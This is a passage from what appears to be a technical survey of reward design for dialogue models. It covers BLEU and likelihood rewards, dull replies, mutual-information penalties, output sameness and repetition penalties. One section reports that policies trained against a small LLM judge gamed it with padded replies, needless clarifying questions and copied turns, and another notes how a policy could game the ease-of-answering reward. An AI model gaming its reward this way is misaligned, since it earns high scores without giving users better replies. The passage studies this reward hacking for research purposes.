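| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
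| GRPO, BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, 8-billion-parameter reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Likelihood training, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Likelihood training, same number of updates | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

BLEU came close to the reward model on Qwen2.5-7B, fell 2.4 points behind on Qwen2.5-3B, and came out slightly ahead on Llama. It is also up to 48 times faster to compute. The comparison with a random reward shows that the gains depended on the scores and didn't come from GRPO alone.

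The last row deserves more attention than the paper's main results give it. Plain imitation of the same reference answers, for the same number of updates, worked better than the BLEU reward on both Qwen models and about as well on Llama. Chang and colleagues point out that the two methods are too different for a strictly fair comparison. Still, much of the benefit seems to have come from having good reference answers, regardless of how they were used in training.

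Because a policy can easily exploit word counts, the researchers also checked the answers by hand. Two co-authors, who had not seen any outputs before, compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B without knowing which model wrote which. The first judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the second in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so two equally good models could both score well above 50%. The second annotator preferred the other model's answer in the remaining 47.5%. The annotators' agreement was only fair, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.34 on the pairs where both had a preference. The check rules out a collapse like the one in the ROUGE-trained summaries, but it could have missed a moderate difference in quality.

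Training could still achieve little if the references were poorly chosen. With Gemini's long references, the average score after training was 34.6, hardly above the starting model's. Those references averaged about 670 tokens, but the policy could write at most 512, so the brevity penalty would often have reduced the reward however good the answer was. Using five references at once gave an average score of 44.2, slightly below the 45.3 from the single Tulu 3 reference.

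### Why this doesn't carry over to small talk

BLEU's success here doesn't contradict its failure on casual conversation, because the data were very different. Chang and colleagues excluded every comparison in which the request or either answer had fewer than ten words, which removes most small talk, such as "Quiet, I finally fixed the bike."

Good answers to the remaining requests often share a lot of content. One test question is how many Chinese paddlefish are left in the wild. The answers from all three trained models include the Yangtze and a last sighting in 2003, and a good reference probably would too. A long answer also has many more words and phrases for BLEU to count than a six-word reply. But shared content is not enough if the wording varies too much. BLEU scores matched human judgments poorly on mathematical requests, probably because there are many ways to write the same correct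 result.

The references also differed in quality. A strong language model's answer is usually better than what the policy would have written, so moving toward it tends to improve the policy. A random Twitter user's reply is only one of many things someone might have said, so moving toward it may not help.

Finally, GRPO compares replies only with other replies to the same message. Liu and colleagues calculated their correlations across different conversations, where some references are easier to match than others. Suppose a good and a bad reply get BLEU scores of 0.05 and 0.02 in one conversation, and 0.30 and 0.25 in another. BLEU ranks both pairs correctly, but in the pooled data the second conversation's bad reply scores higher than the first one's good reply, an error that comparing within a group avoids.

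It cannot help when the ranking within a conversation is wrong. In the cinema example, BLEU scores the self-contradictory copy of the reference far higher than the sensible reply, so GRPO would train the policy toward the copy.

### Overlap, similarity of meaning, and likelihood

BLEU and ROUGE compare the policy's reply with a reference by counting shared words. A developer can instead have an LLM judge compare their meanings, or reward the policy for giving the reference a high probability.

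| Use of the reference | What raises the reward | Treatment of a good but different reply |
|---|---|---|
| Surface overlap | Sharing words and phrases with the reference | Low reward |
| Judged similarity | Making the same point as the reference, according to a judge | Low reward, even from a perfect judge |
| Likelihood | Giving the reference a high probability | No direct score; it stays probable if people often reply that way |

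The first two rewards favour the single reply that is most likely to match, while likelihood favours a spread of replies. Suppose 60% of people accept an invitation and 40% decline. If a matching reply scores 1 and any other scores 0, a policy that always accepts averages 0.6. One that accepts 60% of the time averages only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so training pushes the policy toward always accepting.

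With log-probability as the reward, the 60/40 policy scores 0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4, or about −0.67. A policy that accepts 99% of the time scores about −1.85, because the reward penalises it heavily whenever the person declined. The best policy under this reward gives each reply as often as people do.

### Predicting the next turn in everyday conversation

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) compared judged similarity with likelihood as rewards for small talk. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model with 3 billion parameters, on DailyDialog, the collection of everyday conversations for which Gupta and colleagues had gathered extra references. They tested each reward both with the model writing out some reasoning before its reply and with it replying directly.

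For the judged reward, the policy wrote 16 replies at each point in a conversation, and another copy of the same 3-billion-parameter model judged them. The judge gave each reply two scores from 0 to 1, one for how similar its meaning was to that of the real human reply and one for how much of the human reply's information it contained. The sum of the two scores rose during training to about 1.4 without reasoning and 1.8 with it.

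For the likelihood reward without reasoning, the researchers used ordinary likelihood training on the human replies. Adding reasoning is harder, because the probability of the human reply y now depends on the reasoning z, and nobody can add up the results for every possible z. They instead maximised an average that is never higher than the log-probability they wanted:

log p(y | x) ≥ E[ log p(y | x, z) ]

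where x is the conversation so far and the average runs over samples of z. Suppose the model has two equally likely lines of reasoning, and the human reply has probability 0.4 after one and 0.1 after the other. The true probability is 0.25, with a logarithm of −1.39, and the average of the two logarithms is −1.61. Each update makes the human reply more probable after whatever reasoning the model sampled. It also makes the first line of reasoning more probable, since its log-probability of −0.92 beats the average, and the second less so.

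The researchers then measured the average log-probability the models assigned to human replies they had not seen in training. Two annotators also compared 100 replies from each model with the human ones, without knowing which was which, and chose the more appropriate reply or declared a tie. A win rate of 50% would mean the model's replies were judged as appropriate as the human ones overall.

| Training | Log-probability of human replies | Win rate against the human reply |
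|---|---|---|
| Initial model | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| LLM judge, no reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| LLM judge, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Likelihood, no reasoning | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Likelihood, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The fall in log-probability under the judge does not by itself show that the replies got worse. As the invitation example shows, any reward for matching concentrates probability on a few replies, so other human replies become less likely. Reference answers can also become less likely while a model improves. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026), a model was rewarded for correct answers to mathematics problems. Its success rate rose from 14% to 38%, while the average log-probability of the reference answers fell from −2.57 to −3.55.

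The win rates are much stronger evidence. The judge-trained models did not win a single comparison, although their rewards had risen throughout training. Gandhi and colleagues describe several ways in which the policies exploited the judge:

- writing extremely long replies
- restating details from the conversation
- asking unnecessary clarifying questions
- putting several alternative replies in parentheses
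- repeating recent turns word for word

Filters stopped some of the simpler tricks, and the researchers tried a reward based on length, but other exploits then appeared. Replies were long partly because the information score measured how much of the human reply's content they included, with no penalty for anything extra. A reply that covered many possibilities was therefore more likely to include the right one. Reasoning made the problem worse, perhaps because it helped the policy find replies that satisfied the criteria.

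A stronger judge might have done better. The exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers considered too expensive for training. Even that model's scores correlated only modestly with human ratings on 50 test samples, at 0.34 for the intention behind a reply and 0.35 for style. The two criteria that the researchers kept both had correlations above 0.5. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can thoroughly exploit a small judge that is given the reference answer, but it doesn't show how well a strong judge would resist.

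The win rates are also too imprecise to rank the two likelihood methods. With only 100 conversations, each figure could be off by up to about ten points, far more than the gap between 47.25% and 49.75%. The evidence for adding reasoning comes mainly from the log-probabilities.

### Likelihood rewards for longer texts

Other researchers have used the likelihood of a reference to train models on stories and other open-ended writing. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, had a model plan the next chapter of a recently published book. They rewarded each plan by how much it helped a second model predict the real next chapter. Expert judges strongly preferred chapters based on these plans to those from the baselines.

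A vague plan can earn some of this reward, since a remark that the chapter is interesting fits almost any book. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) therefore subtracts a term for how likely the plan makes a random chapter from a different book, so the plan has to favour the right chapter over unrelated ones.

Most words in a long reference answer are easy to predict whatever the model's reasoning, so averaging the probabilities of all the words dilutes the reward signal. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) gives more weight to the words whose probability varies most across samples of the model's reasoning.

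*OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) ranks several outputs for the same prompt by how probable each one makes the reference answer. An output's reward is the share of the others that it beats, plus a reward for useful self-correction during reasoning. On WritingBench, a test of writing ability, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 78.2, compared with 76.6 for likelihood training alone and 76.4 when the researchers replaced their reward with an LLM judge's scores against a list of criteria. Language models did the grading. The researchers leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

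Kwiatkowski and colleagues found a reason for caution about such gains when they compared several likelihood rewards, with reasoning, on general instructions and mathematical proofs. Rewarding the plain probability of the reference failed on these long texts. For instance, a 100-token reference with a probability of 0.4 per token has a total probability of about 10⁻⁴⁰, which gives the policy almost nothing to learn from. The log-probability, about −92, still responds to small improvements.

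Yet even the log-probability reward only matched ordinary likelihood training. On the general instructions, Qwen2.5-3B's average log-probability for the reference answers rose from −1.40 to −0.89 with either method. With the reward, the model's reasoning shrank from 84 tokens to 17, including formatting, so the training had largely become likelihood training. Preventing this with a length penalty made the results worse.

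This seems to conflict with the benefit that Gandhi and colleagues found from reasoning, but the length of the replies may explain the difference. In the experiments by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, reasoning did help on mathematics problems with short answers. They suggest that a model can do some of its thinking inside the network while it writes a long answer, but not while it writes a short one. A turn in DailyDialog is usually a sentence or two. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) criticises the testing of two earlier likelihood methods because it used only answers of about ten words, too short for open-ended writing, but that length is normal for small talk.

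### Predicting a reply and choosing a good one

Likelihood was the most successful use of a reference on DailyDialog, but it rewards predicting what a person would say, which is different from replying well. In one test conversation, someone says their cat ran away and they still hope she will come back. The model trained with reasoning replies that it is sorry, then adds, "I've got a cat too. She's very cute." Gandhi and colleagues consider this empathetic. A person might say this, but a more thoughtful friend would probably not bring up their own cat at that moment.

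The difference matters most when people's usual replies are poor. A simulated user for testing a chatbot should be as curt, evasive or confused as real users, so likelihood is a sensible reward for it. A chatbot that people talk to for company, however, should do better than the average speaker in its training data.

The win rates narrow this gap somewhat, because the annotators chose the more appropriate reply rather than the more predictable one. But they looked at one reply at a time, so a chatbot could win individual comparisons with a pleasant remark that it makes in every conversation. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) warns of a similar problem in story writing, where a model can win more comparisons with human stories while relying on a few templates. The paper therefore also measures how varied the stories are.

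Likelihood offers some protection against such a collapse because it favours the whole range of human replies, including "I don't know", in roughly the proportions people use them.

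## Dull replies: why models produce them and how a likelihood penalty works

Early neural chatbots answered "I don't know" far more often than people do. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a sequence-to-sequence model on film subtitles, in which 0.45% of sentences contained the words "I don't know". Four stock replies, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of the model's output.

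### What makes a reply dull

A dull reply fits almost any message and adds nothing to the conversation. Short replies often aren't dull. "Twenty-five." fully answers "How old are you?" and would make no sense after most other messages. A cautious reply can also be useful. Someone who says "It might be a sprain, but get an X-ray if you can't stand on it" commits to very little, but the reply fits the specific message and gives the other person something to do.

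An honest "I don't know" is harder to classify. It fits almost any question, so it meets half of the definition of a dull reply, and it would be dull in answer to "What's your name?" But if a user asks what their grandmother ate for breakfast on the day they were born, "I don't know" isn't dull, because it tells them that the chatbot can't help and that they should ask elsewhere. "I don't know, but an older relative might" would be better.

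Whether a reply is dull depends on the message and on what the speaker knows, and a program that searches for stock phrases has access to neither. Frequency also matters. Li and colleagues point out that an occasional "I don't know" might pass unnoticed in a natural conversation, but a chatbot that always answers this way will seem uncooperative.

### Why dull replies win on probability

Dull replies are common in the training data and suit many messages. They also have the advantage that people word them in much the same way. *Teaching Machines to Converse*, Li's dissertation, describes dull replies as all dull in a similar way, and diverse replies as diverse in different ways.

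Suppose 1,000 people answer the question "What are you doing tonight?" Twenty say "I don't know", and the other 980 each describe a different plan. A model that has learned these proportions exactly gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.02 and each plan a probability of 0.001. If the model always outputs the most probable reply, it will answer "I don't know" every time, even though 98% of people described a plan.

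The model in this example has learned its data correctly, but the rule for choosing a reply makes it dull. Li and colleagues used beam search, which builds replies word by word and keeps the most probable partial sentences, in this case 200. Drawing replies at random according to their probabilities would bring "I don't know" back down to 2% of replies. Li and colleagues acknowledged this option but preferred finding a better objective to adding noise to a poor one.

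Their model scored dull replies higher than specific ones even on simple questions. For "What is your name?", "I don't know." had an average log-probability of −0.91 per word, compared with −1.55 for "My name is Robert." For "How old are you?", both "I don't know." and "I'm fine." scored higher than "Twenty-five." A common phrase can therefore score higher than a relevant answer even when, like "I'm fine.", it doesn't answer the question.

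*Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, a short review by Jiang and de Rijke (2018), discusses this account along with three others. According to one, replies are dull because the model lacks variability, always giving the same reply to the same message. Some researchers therefore feed the decoder an extra random vector, drawn anew for each reply. Jiang and de Rijke object that all the added variety then comes from the random vector, while the underlying model is no better than before.

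Another explanation is that the message has too little influence on the reply. The decoder receives the message at the start, and the message's effect fades as the reply gets longer. Attention, a mechanism that lets the decoder draw on individual words of the message at every step, helps but often focuses on only a few of them. Running several attention mechanisms side by side made replies more varied.

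This explanation complements the one about frequency. If the message had no influence at all, p(reply given message) would equal p(reply), and the model would always choose the most common reply in the data. A weak influence would also favor common replies, though less strongly, which could explain "I'm fine" as an answer to a question about age. It also fits another observation by Li and colleagues, that their model gave reasonable replies to simple messages such as "How are you doing?" but fell back on stock phrases as messages became more complex.

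Jiang and de Rijke add an explanation of their own, which is that models are too confident in each next word. In the replies they plotted, the highest probability tended to grow from step to step, and the last words were repetitive or irrelevant. They suggest subtracting a multiple of the entropy from the training loss:

L = −log p(correct word) − β H, where H = −Σ p log p

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability across words. Two words at 50% each have an entropy of 0.69, while a 90%/10% split has 0.33, so this loss favours the more even spread.

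The evidence for this account is thin. The plots cover one message, and a model's confidence should rise within any set phrase. After "I don't know what you are", almost any English speaker would predict "talking". No one had published a test of the remedy on dull replies either. Making probabilities more even changes the most probable reply only if it also changes how the replies rank.

### Subtracting the reply's general popularity

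The remedy of Li and colleagues targets replies that are probable whatever the message. Instead of choosing the reply T with the highest log p(T | S), where S is the message, their program chooses the one with the highest value of

log p(T | S) − λ log p(T)

The second term uses the probability of the reply without any message. The weight λ sets how strong the penalty is, and λ = 0 restores the original rule. When λ is 1, the score equals log [p(S, T) / (p(S) p(T))], the pointwise mutual information of the message and the reply. It measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance.

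Here is an example with invented numbers for the message "How old are you?":

| Reply | log p(T given S) | log p(T) | Score with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | −3.0 | −5.0 | −3.0 + 2.5 = −0.5 |
| "Twenty-five." | −4.5 | −10.0 | −4.5 + 5.0 = 0.5 |

The dull reply scores higher on likelihood alone, but the penalty lowers its score more because "I don't know" is common everywhere, while "Twenty-five" is rare outside questions about numbers. The two replies tie at λ = 0.3, and the specific one scores higher at any larger weight.

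The formula also handles an honest "I don't know" better than a list of banned phrases would. If people usually answer a certain question that way, log p(T | S) might be −1.0 instead of −3.0, and the score would rise to 1.5. But the higher score reflects what speakers in the training data, such as film characters, didn't know, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot knows the answer.

The same objective has a second form. Bayes' theorem gives log p(T) = log p(T | S) + log p(S) − log p(S | T). Substituting this into the score, and dropping log p(S) because it is the same for every reply, leaves

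(1 − λ) log p(T | S) + λ log p(S | T)

The new term is the backward probability, the probability of the message given the reply. It is low for "I don't know", which reveals little about the message, and higher for "Twenty-five", which strongly suggests a question about age. If log p(S) is −8 in the example, the backward log-probabilities are −6.0 for "I don't know" and −2.5 for "Twenty-five". The new scores are −4.5 and −3.5, so the gap is still 1.0.

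The two forms are mathematically equivalent but fail in different ways. Subtracting log p(T) penalises fluent sentences as well as dull ones, because both are probable. The first term should in theory rule out ungrammatical replies whenever λ is below 1, but the program still selected some, perhaps because the two probabilities are imperfect estimates and need not be consistent with each other. Grammatical errors tended to come later in a reply, so Li and colleagues applied the penalty only to the first few words, which largely determine the rest.

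The backward form has a different problem, because the probability of a message given a reply can't be computed until the reply is complete. The program first has to generate a long list of complete replies with the ordinary model and then rerank them using both terms. The listed replies are usually grammatical, but if they are all dull, the top-ranked one will be too. According to *Teaching Machines to Converse*, the candidates often differ only in punctuation or small changes of word form. During beam search, the dissertation's method therefore penalizes continuations that rank low among those of the same partial sentence. Fewer near-copies stay on the list, which leaves more room for replies that began differently.

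Neither method changes the trained network. Li and colleagues used the scores only to choose replies, partly so they could adjust λ without retraining it.

### Measuring variety with distinct-n

To see whether replies became more varied, Li and colleagues counted the different n-grams in a system's whole output:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of words

If a chatbot replies "I don't know" ten times, it produces 30 words in total but only three different words. Distinct-1 is 3/30 = 0.10, and distinct-2 is 2/30, or about 0.07, since the only bigrams are "I don't" and "don't know". Ten answers in which no word appeared twice would have a distinct-1 of 1.

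In the results below, "anti-LM" is the version that subtracts log p(T), and "backward" is the version that uses the probability of the message.

| Data and method | BLEU | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, likelihood | 4.31 | 0.023 | 0.107 |
| Twitter, anti-LM | 4.86 | 0.033 | 0.175 |
| Twitter, backward | 5.22 | 0.051 | 0.270 |
| Subtitles, likelihood | 1.28 | 0.0056 | 0.0136 |
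| Subtitles, anti-LM | 1.74 | 0.0184 | 0.066 |
| Subtitles, backward | 1.44 | 0.0103 | 0.0303 |

Both methods increased variety and BLEU. BLEU rose by 21% with the best method on Twitter and by 36% with the best method on subtitles. The backward method did less well on subtitles. Li and colleagues think this is because the ordinary model's candidates were so conservative that reranking them could achieve little.

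The rise in BLEU is weaker evidence of quality than it looks. The researchers chose the weights in their formulas to maximise BLEU on separate development data. The Twitter test conversations were also selected partly for how interesting the replies were, so a dull reply was unlikely to match the references. The results do show that a system's replies can become more varied without becoming less similar to what people said.

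Crowd workers also compared the backward method with ordinary likelihood on 1,000 Twitter messages, with five judges per pair. They preferred the backward method by an average of 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.14). However, the judges had instructions to prefer replies specific to the conversation over generic ones, so the comparison was partly based on the assumption that specific replies are better.

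More varied replies don't always make sense. Under the new scoring, the candidate answers to "How old are you?" included "Twenty-eight." but also "Long." When asked how long it takes to learn a drill, the Twitter model replied, "Like 2 weeks ago!!" An older system based on machine translation scored 0.351 on distinct-2, a measure of variety, compared with 0.270 for the backward method, but judges preferred the backward method by 0.29.

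Distinct-n falls as the output grows, because new words become rarer. Ten copies of "I don't know" have a distinct-1 of 0.10, while a thousand copies have a distinct-1 of 0.001. Scores are therefore comparable only between outputs of similar size.

### The ease-of-answering reward

Mutual information compares a reply with the message before it. In the 2016 system, Li and colleagues added a reward that looks ahead to the next turn. They wrote a list of eight dull replies, including "I have no idea" and "I don't know what you are talking about", and calculated how probable each one would be as an answer to the chatbot's reply a:

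r₁ = −(1/8) Σ (1/Nₛ) log p(s | a)

The sum runs over the eight listed replies s, and dividing by Nₛ, the number of words in s, corrects for length. The minus sign makes the reward high when the dull replies are improbable.

Suppose someone asks "How was your weekend?" and the list has only two phrases. With invented log-probabilities, two candidate replies might score as follows:

| Candidate reply a | "I have no idea" (4 words) | "I don't know what you are talking about" (8 words) | r₁ |
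|---|---|---|---|
| "Fine." | −8 / 4 = −2.0 | −12 / 8 = −1.5 | 1.75 |
| "Too short. Yours?" | −14 / 4 = −3.5 | −20 / 8 = −2.5 | 3.00 |

"Too short. Yours?" earns more because a listener is less likely to answer it with either phrase.

The reward penalises a reply for inviting a dull answer, so it penalises a dull reply only indirectly, depending on what the listener would say next. If the chatbot replies "I don't know" and the averages for the two listed phrases are −3.2 and −2.4, the reward is 2.80, well above the reward for "Fine." In practice, though, dull replies often lead to more dull replies. In one simulated conversation from the earlier mutual-information model, two copies of the model fell into a loop, with one repeating "I don't know what you are talking about" and the other giving an equally dull answer each time.

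The average of log-probabilities also differs from the chance of receiving a dull answer, because making an already unlikely phrase even less likely can offset another phrase that is fairly likely. If a third candidate gave "I have no idea" a log-probability of −6 and the longer phrase −40, the averages per word would be −1.5 and −5.0, and the reward would be 3.25, the highest of the three. Yet the chance that the listener says "I have no idea" would be e⁻⁶, or about 0.25%, which is roughly 3,000 times the chance after "Too short. Yours?"

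### What the reward assumes

The reward uses eight phrases to represent all dull answers. Li and colleagues admit that the list is incomplete but argue that many other dull replies lie in similar regions of the model's vector space, so a reply that makes the listed phrases unlikely should make the others unlikely too. This is plausible for close paraphrases such as "I haven't a clue". It is less convincing for "Okay" or "See you later", which are dull without expressing ignorance or confusion. Another simulated conversation got stuck with both speakers repeating "See you later." A farewell could earn a good reward while ending the conversation, because "I have no idea" would be a strange answer to it.

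The reward also relies on a model to predict what the listener will say. Li and colleagues used the original likelihood-trained network for this and kept it fixed while the policy changed. If the policy itself had made these predictions, training could have raised the reward by making the eight phrases improbable after every reply, without making any reply easier to answer.

A fixed listener still has the faults of its training data. The subtitle collection doesn't record who speaks each line, so the training procedure treated each line as a full turn. As a result, some of the "answers" in the data are the same character continuing to speak, or the start of another scene. The network learns to predict the next subtitle, which is only a rough guide to how a person would answer a chatbot. It also overuses dull replies. If it overestimated their likelihood equally after every candidate, the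 ranking wouldn't change, because it depends only on differences in reward, but nobody had checked whether it did.

The largest assumption is that a good turn is easy to answer. This is reasonable for small talk, where a reply such as "Fine." leaves the other person to keep the conversation going. But "What would you do if you didn't have to earn a living?" might first draw "I have no idea" and still lead to a better conversation than a remark about the weather. A clear answer to a factual question may need no reply. And "I don't know what you are talking about" is a fair response to nonsense, so the reward measures partly whether a reply makes sense and partly whether it is engaging.

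Li and colleagues also relied on the assumption when selecting their data. From 10 million subtitle messages, they chose the 0.8 million least likely to draw the reply "I don't know what you are talking about" and used them to open simulated conversations. The policy was therefore trained on few messages that are hard to answer. Human judges found the trained system's replies easier to respond to, which supports the reward as a measure of that quality but leaves open whether it makes a conversation good.

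### The pull towards questions

A question narrows the range of likely replies. After "Why are you asking?", the likely answers are reasons, which leaves less probability for the eight dull phrases. A statement such as "I'm 16" narrows the range less. Adding a question to the end of a reply is therefore an easy way to raise the reward.

Even plain questions can lead to dull answers. In the 2015 results, "I don't know" was the top-scoring answer to "What are you doing?", "What is your name?" and "How old are you?". The questions that earn the highest reward should be those that anyone can answer and that fit smoothly into the conversation.

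The trained policy moved in this direction. Li and colleagues note that it tends to end a turn with another question and hand the conversation back to the user. Of nine sample replies in their paper, four end with a question, compared with one of nine from the mutual-information model. For example, the trained policy answers "How old are you?" with "I'm 16, why are you asking?", while the mutual-information model answers "I'm 16." The sample is small, and the researchers did not train a version with this reward alone, so the other rewards may also have contributed.

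"I'm 16, why are you asking?" answers a question about age and keeps the conversation going, whereas replying "What's yours?" to "What's your full name?" returns the question without answering it. The formula for r₁ contains the reply a but not the message before it, so "What's yours?" gets the same r₁ score whether or not it is a sensible response. A policy could therefore score well on r₁ by asking one easily answered question after every message, and that question would itself become a reply that fits anything and adds little. Only the other parts of the total reward, which compare the reply with earlier turns, discourage this.

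### Sameness in current models

Current assistants rarely answer a plain question with "I don't know what you are talking about". Researchers now worry more about sameness, where a model gives nearly the same answer each time it receives an open-ended request. Such an answer can be specific and well written, so it is not necessarily dull by the definition above.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots. They drew the answers at random instead of always taking the most probable one. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, and the average similarity for pairs of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media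 page about success and wealth.

For comparison, the researchers give 0.1 to 0.2 as the similarity of random pairs of answers, but most such pairs respond to different requests and share no topic. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead compared answers that express different ideas in response to the same request, such as one that calls time a river and another that calls it a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs were above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 about two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

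Counting ideas shows repetition more clearly than the similarity scores do. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. But the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither study has a matched set of human answers, so nobody knows how much more repetitive the models are than people.

*Verbalized Sampling* offers an explanation that resembles the old one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people who rate answers tend to prefer typical text, and that reward models learn this preference. They write the learned reward as

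r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log p_base(y | x)

plus a noise term. Here r_true is the real quality of answer y to request x, and p_base is its probability under the base model, meaning the model before any training as an assistant. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, they estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. More probable answers therefore received higher ratings for helpfulness. Part of this may be a real difference in quality, since probable text can also be clearer, and equal correctness doesn't rule that out.

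Even a small α can matter a great deal after training. With the usual penalty β for drifting from the starting model, the best policy for equally good answers is proportional to

p_base(y | x)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose the base model gives two equally good jokes probabilities of 60% and 40%. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, then γ is 3 and the probabilities become 77% and 23%. If β is 0.05, then γ is 11 and the first joke's probability rises to 99%. The more probable answer dominates, as it did in 2015, but now because of training. Random sampling would have brought back the 980 plans in the example of the 1,000 people, but here it would still produce the same joke 99 times out of 100.

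Evidence from other models is consistent with the idea that the probabilities themselves are too concentrated. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose uniformly at random gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some combinations of model and data produce answers more varied than the target.

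The raters' taste for typical text can't be the whole cause, because models give similar answers before developers use any ratings. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) examined two families of open models at successive stages of training. Answers were already very similar after instruction tuning, which is likelihood training on example requests and answers. Later stages, including training on preferences, increased the similarity only modestly.

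Fortier and colleagues even produced the effect in a base model. Llama 3.1 8B completed a plain sentence about time with varied comparisons, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." at the start, 87% of the completions compared time to a river. They also added one unusual metaphor per topic, such as time as a sandwich, to the instruction tuning data. The model did not learn these from a single example, but it did learn an implausible metaphor for time after five to seven repetitions. They conclude that instruction tuning reveals and strengthens preferences from the original training.

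Training data affect how varied a model's replies are. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed several versions of the Olmo 3 model across 15 tasks. Instruction tuning on worked reasoning from two teacher models removed 62% of the base model's variety in meaning. The version tuned further on broader data was 38% below the base model after instruction tuning. After all training stages, both versions kept a little over a third of the original variety. Versions trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93%.

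On tasks with checkable answers, some of the lost variety was just mistakes. On creative writing, an LLM judge rated the trained models' stories above the base model's in over 97% of comparisons, but the stories also became much more alike. Karouzos and colleagues also found that the wording often stayed varied while the meaning narrowed. For one model's stories, a measure related to distinct-n rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A researcher who relied on distinct-n could therefore miss the narrowing or even report an improvement.

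Researchers disagree about how much a better prompt can increase diversity. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, a study of book reviews and computer code, found that simple changes to prompts and sampling were not enough, and suggests that the root cause may be training models to be assistants. Zhang and colleagues raised diversity in creative writing to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its usual level by asking models for several answers together with their probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues tried prompts that asked for surprising metaphors. With the strongest prompts, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 34%, but the effective number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

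The old explanation therefore holds in part. Models still produce probable answers in place of equally good ones, and training can make this worse. But frequency explains less than it seemed to in 2015. A preliminary analysis by Fortier and colleagues found that frequency in the original training text could not by itself predict which answers a model would converge on. The idea that the answers models converge on fit many different messages mostly does not apply, because "Time is a river" is a poor answer to almost any other request.

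For the same reason, the mutual-information penalty would do little to reduce this kind of sameness. A reader who sees "Time is a river" or "Time is a thief" can easily guess the request, so both have a backward probability close to 1. The remaining term, (1 − λ) log p(T | S), is still higher for "Time is a river".

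## Repetition: what counts as repeating, and how similarity penalties work

A specific, well-written reply can still be bad if the speaker has just said the same thing. To penalise repetition, a program has to compare the reply with some other text, and that text determines which kinds of repetition the program can find.

### Kinds of repetition

*What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) found three kinds of repetition in a chatbot trained for small talk. The chatbot repeated itself within a reply, repeated its own earlier turns, and repeated the other person's words. Speakers can also get stuck repeating a sequence of different turns, and a chatbot can reuse the same stock phrase across conversations.

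| Kind | Example | Text a program has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Within a reply | "I love it, I love it, I love it" | The reply itself |
| Between a speaker's turns | Asking "Do you have any pets?" twice | The speaker's earlier turns |
| In a longer cycle | Asking for a name, then an age, then the name again | The whole conversation |
| Of the partner's words | Answering "I'm a nurse" with "I'm a nurse" | The other speaker's turns |
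| Across conversations | Calling the heroine of every story Elara | Many conversations, and human writing for comparison |

See and colleagues measured what share of the bigrams in each reply had already appeared in the conversation or earlier in the same reply. They compared human replies with those a single network produced using greedy search, which always takes the most probable next word, and using beam search, which kept 20 partial sentences at a time.

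| Replies from | Repeated from own earlier turns | Repeated within the reply | Repeated from the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.65% | 0.38% | 5.10% |
| Network, greedy search | 35.88% | 8.08% | 12.20% |
| Network, beam search | 46.85% | 0.32% | 12.90% |

Beam search removed almost all repetition within replies but made repetition between turns worse. The repetition between turns was the main problem, and it would not show up if each reply were judged separately.

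People repeat things too, often for good reasons. A café worker repeats an order to the customer to check it. Someone who didn't catch a phone number wants to hear the same digits again. "Yes" can be the right answer to two questions in a row. People also repeat words for emphasis, and they answer "Goodbye" with "Goodbye". A similarity score measures how alike two texts are, but not whether the listener needed to hear the second one.

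### The information-flow reward

Li and colleagues wanted each turn to add something new, so they called their repetition penalty the information-flow reward. It compares a speaker's new turn with the same speaker's previous turn. The encoder converts the two turns into vectors, hᵢ and hᵢ₊₁, and the reward is the negative logarithm of their cosine similarity:

r₂ = −log cos(hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁)

| Cosine similarity | r₂ |
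|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
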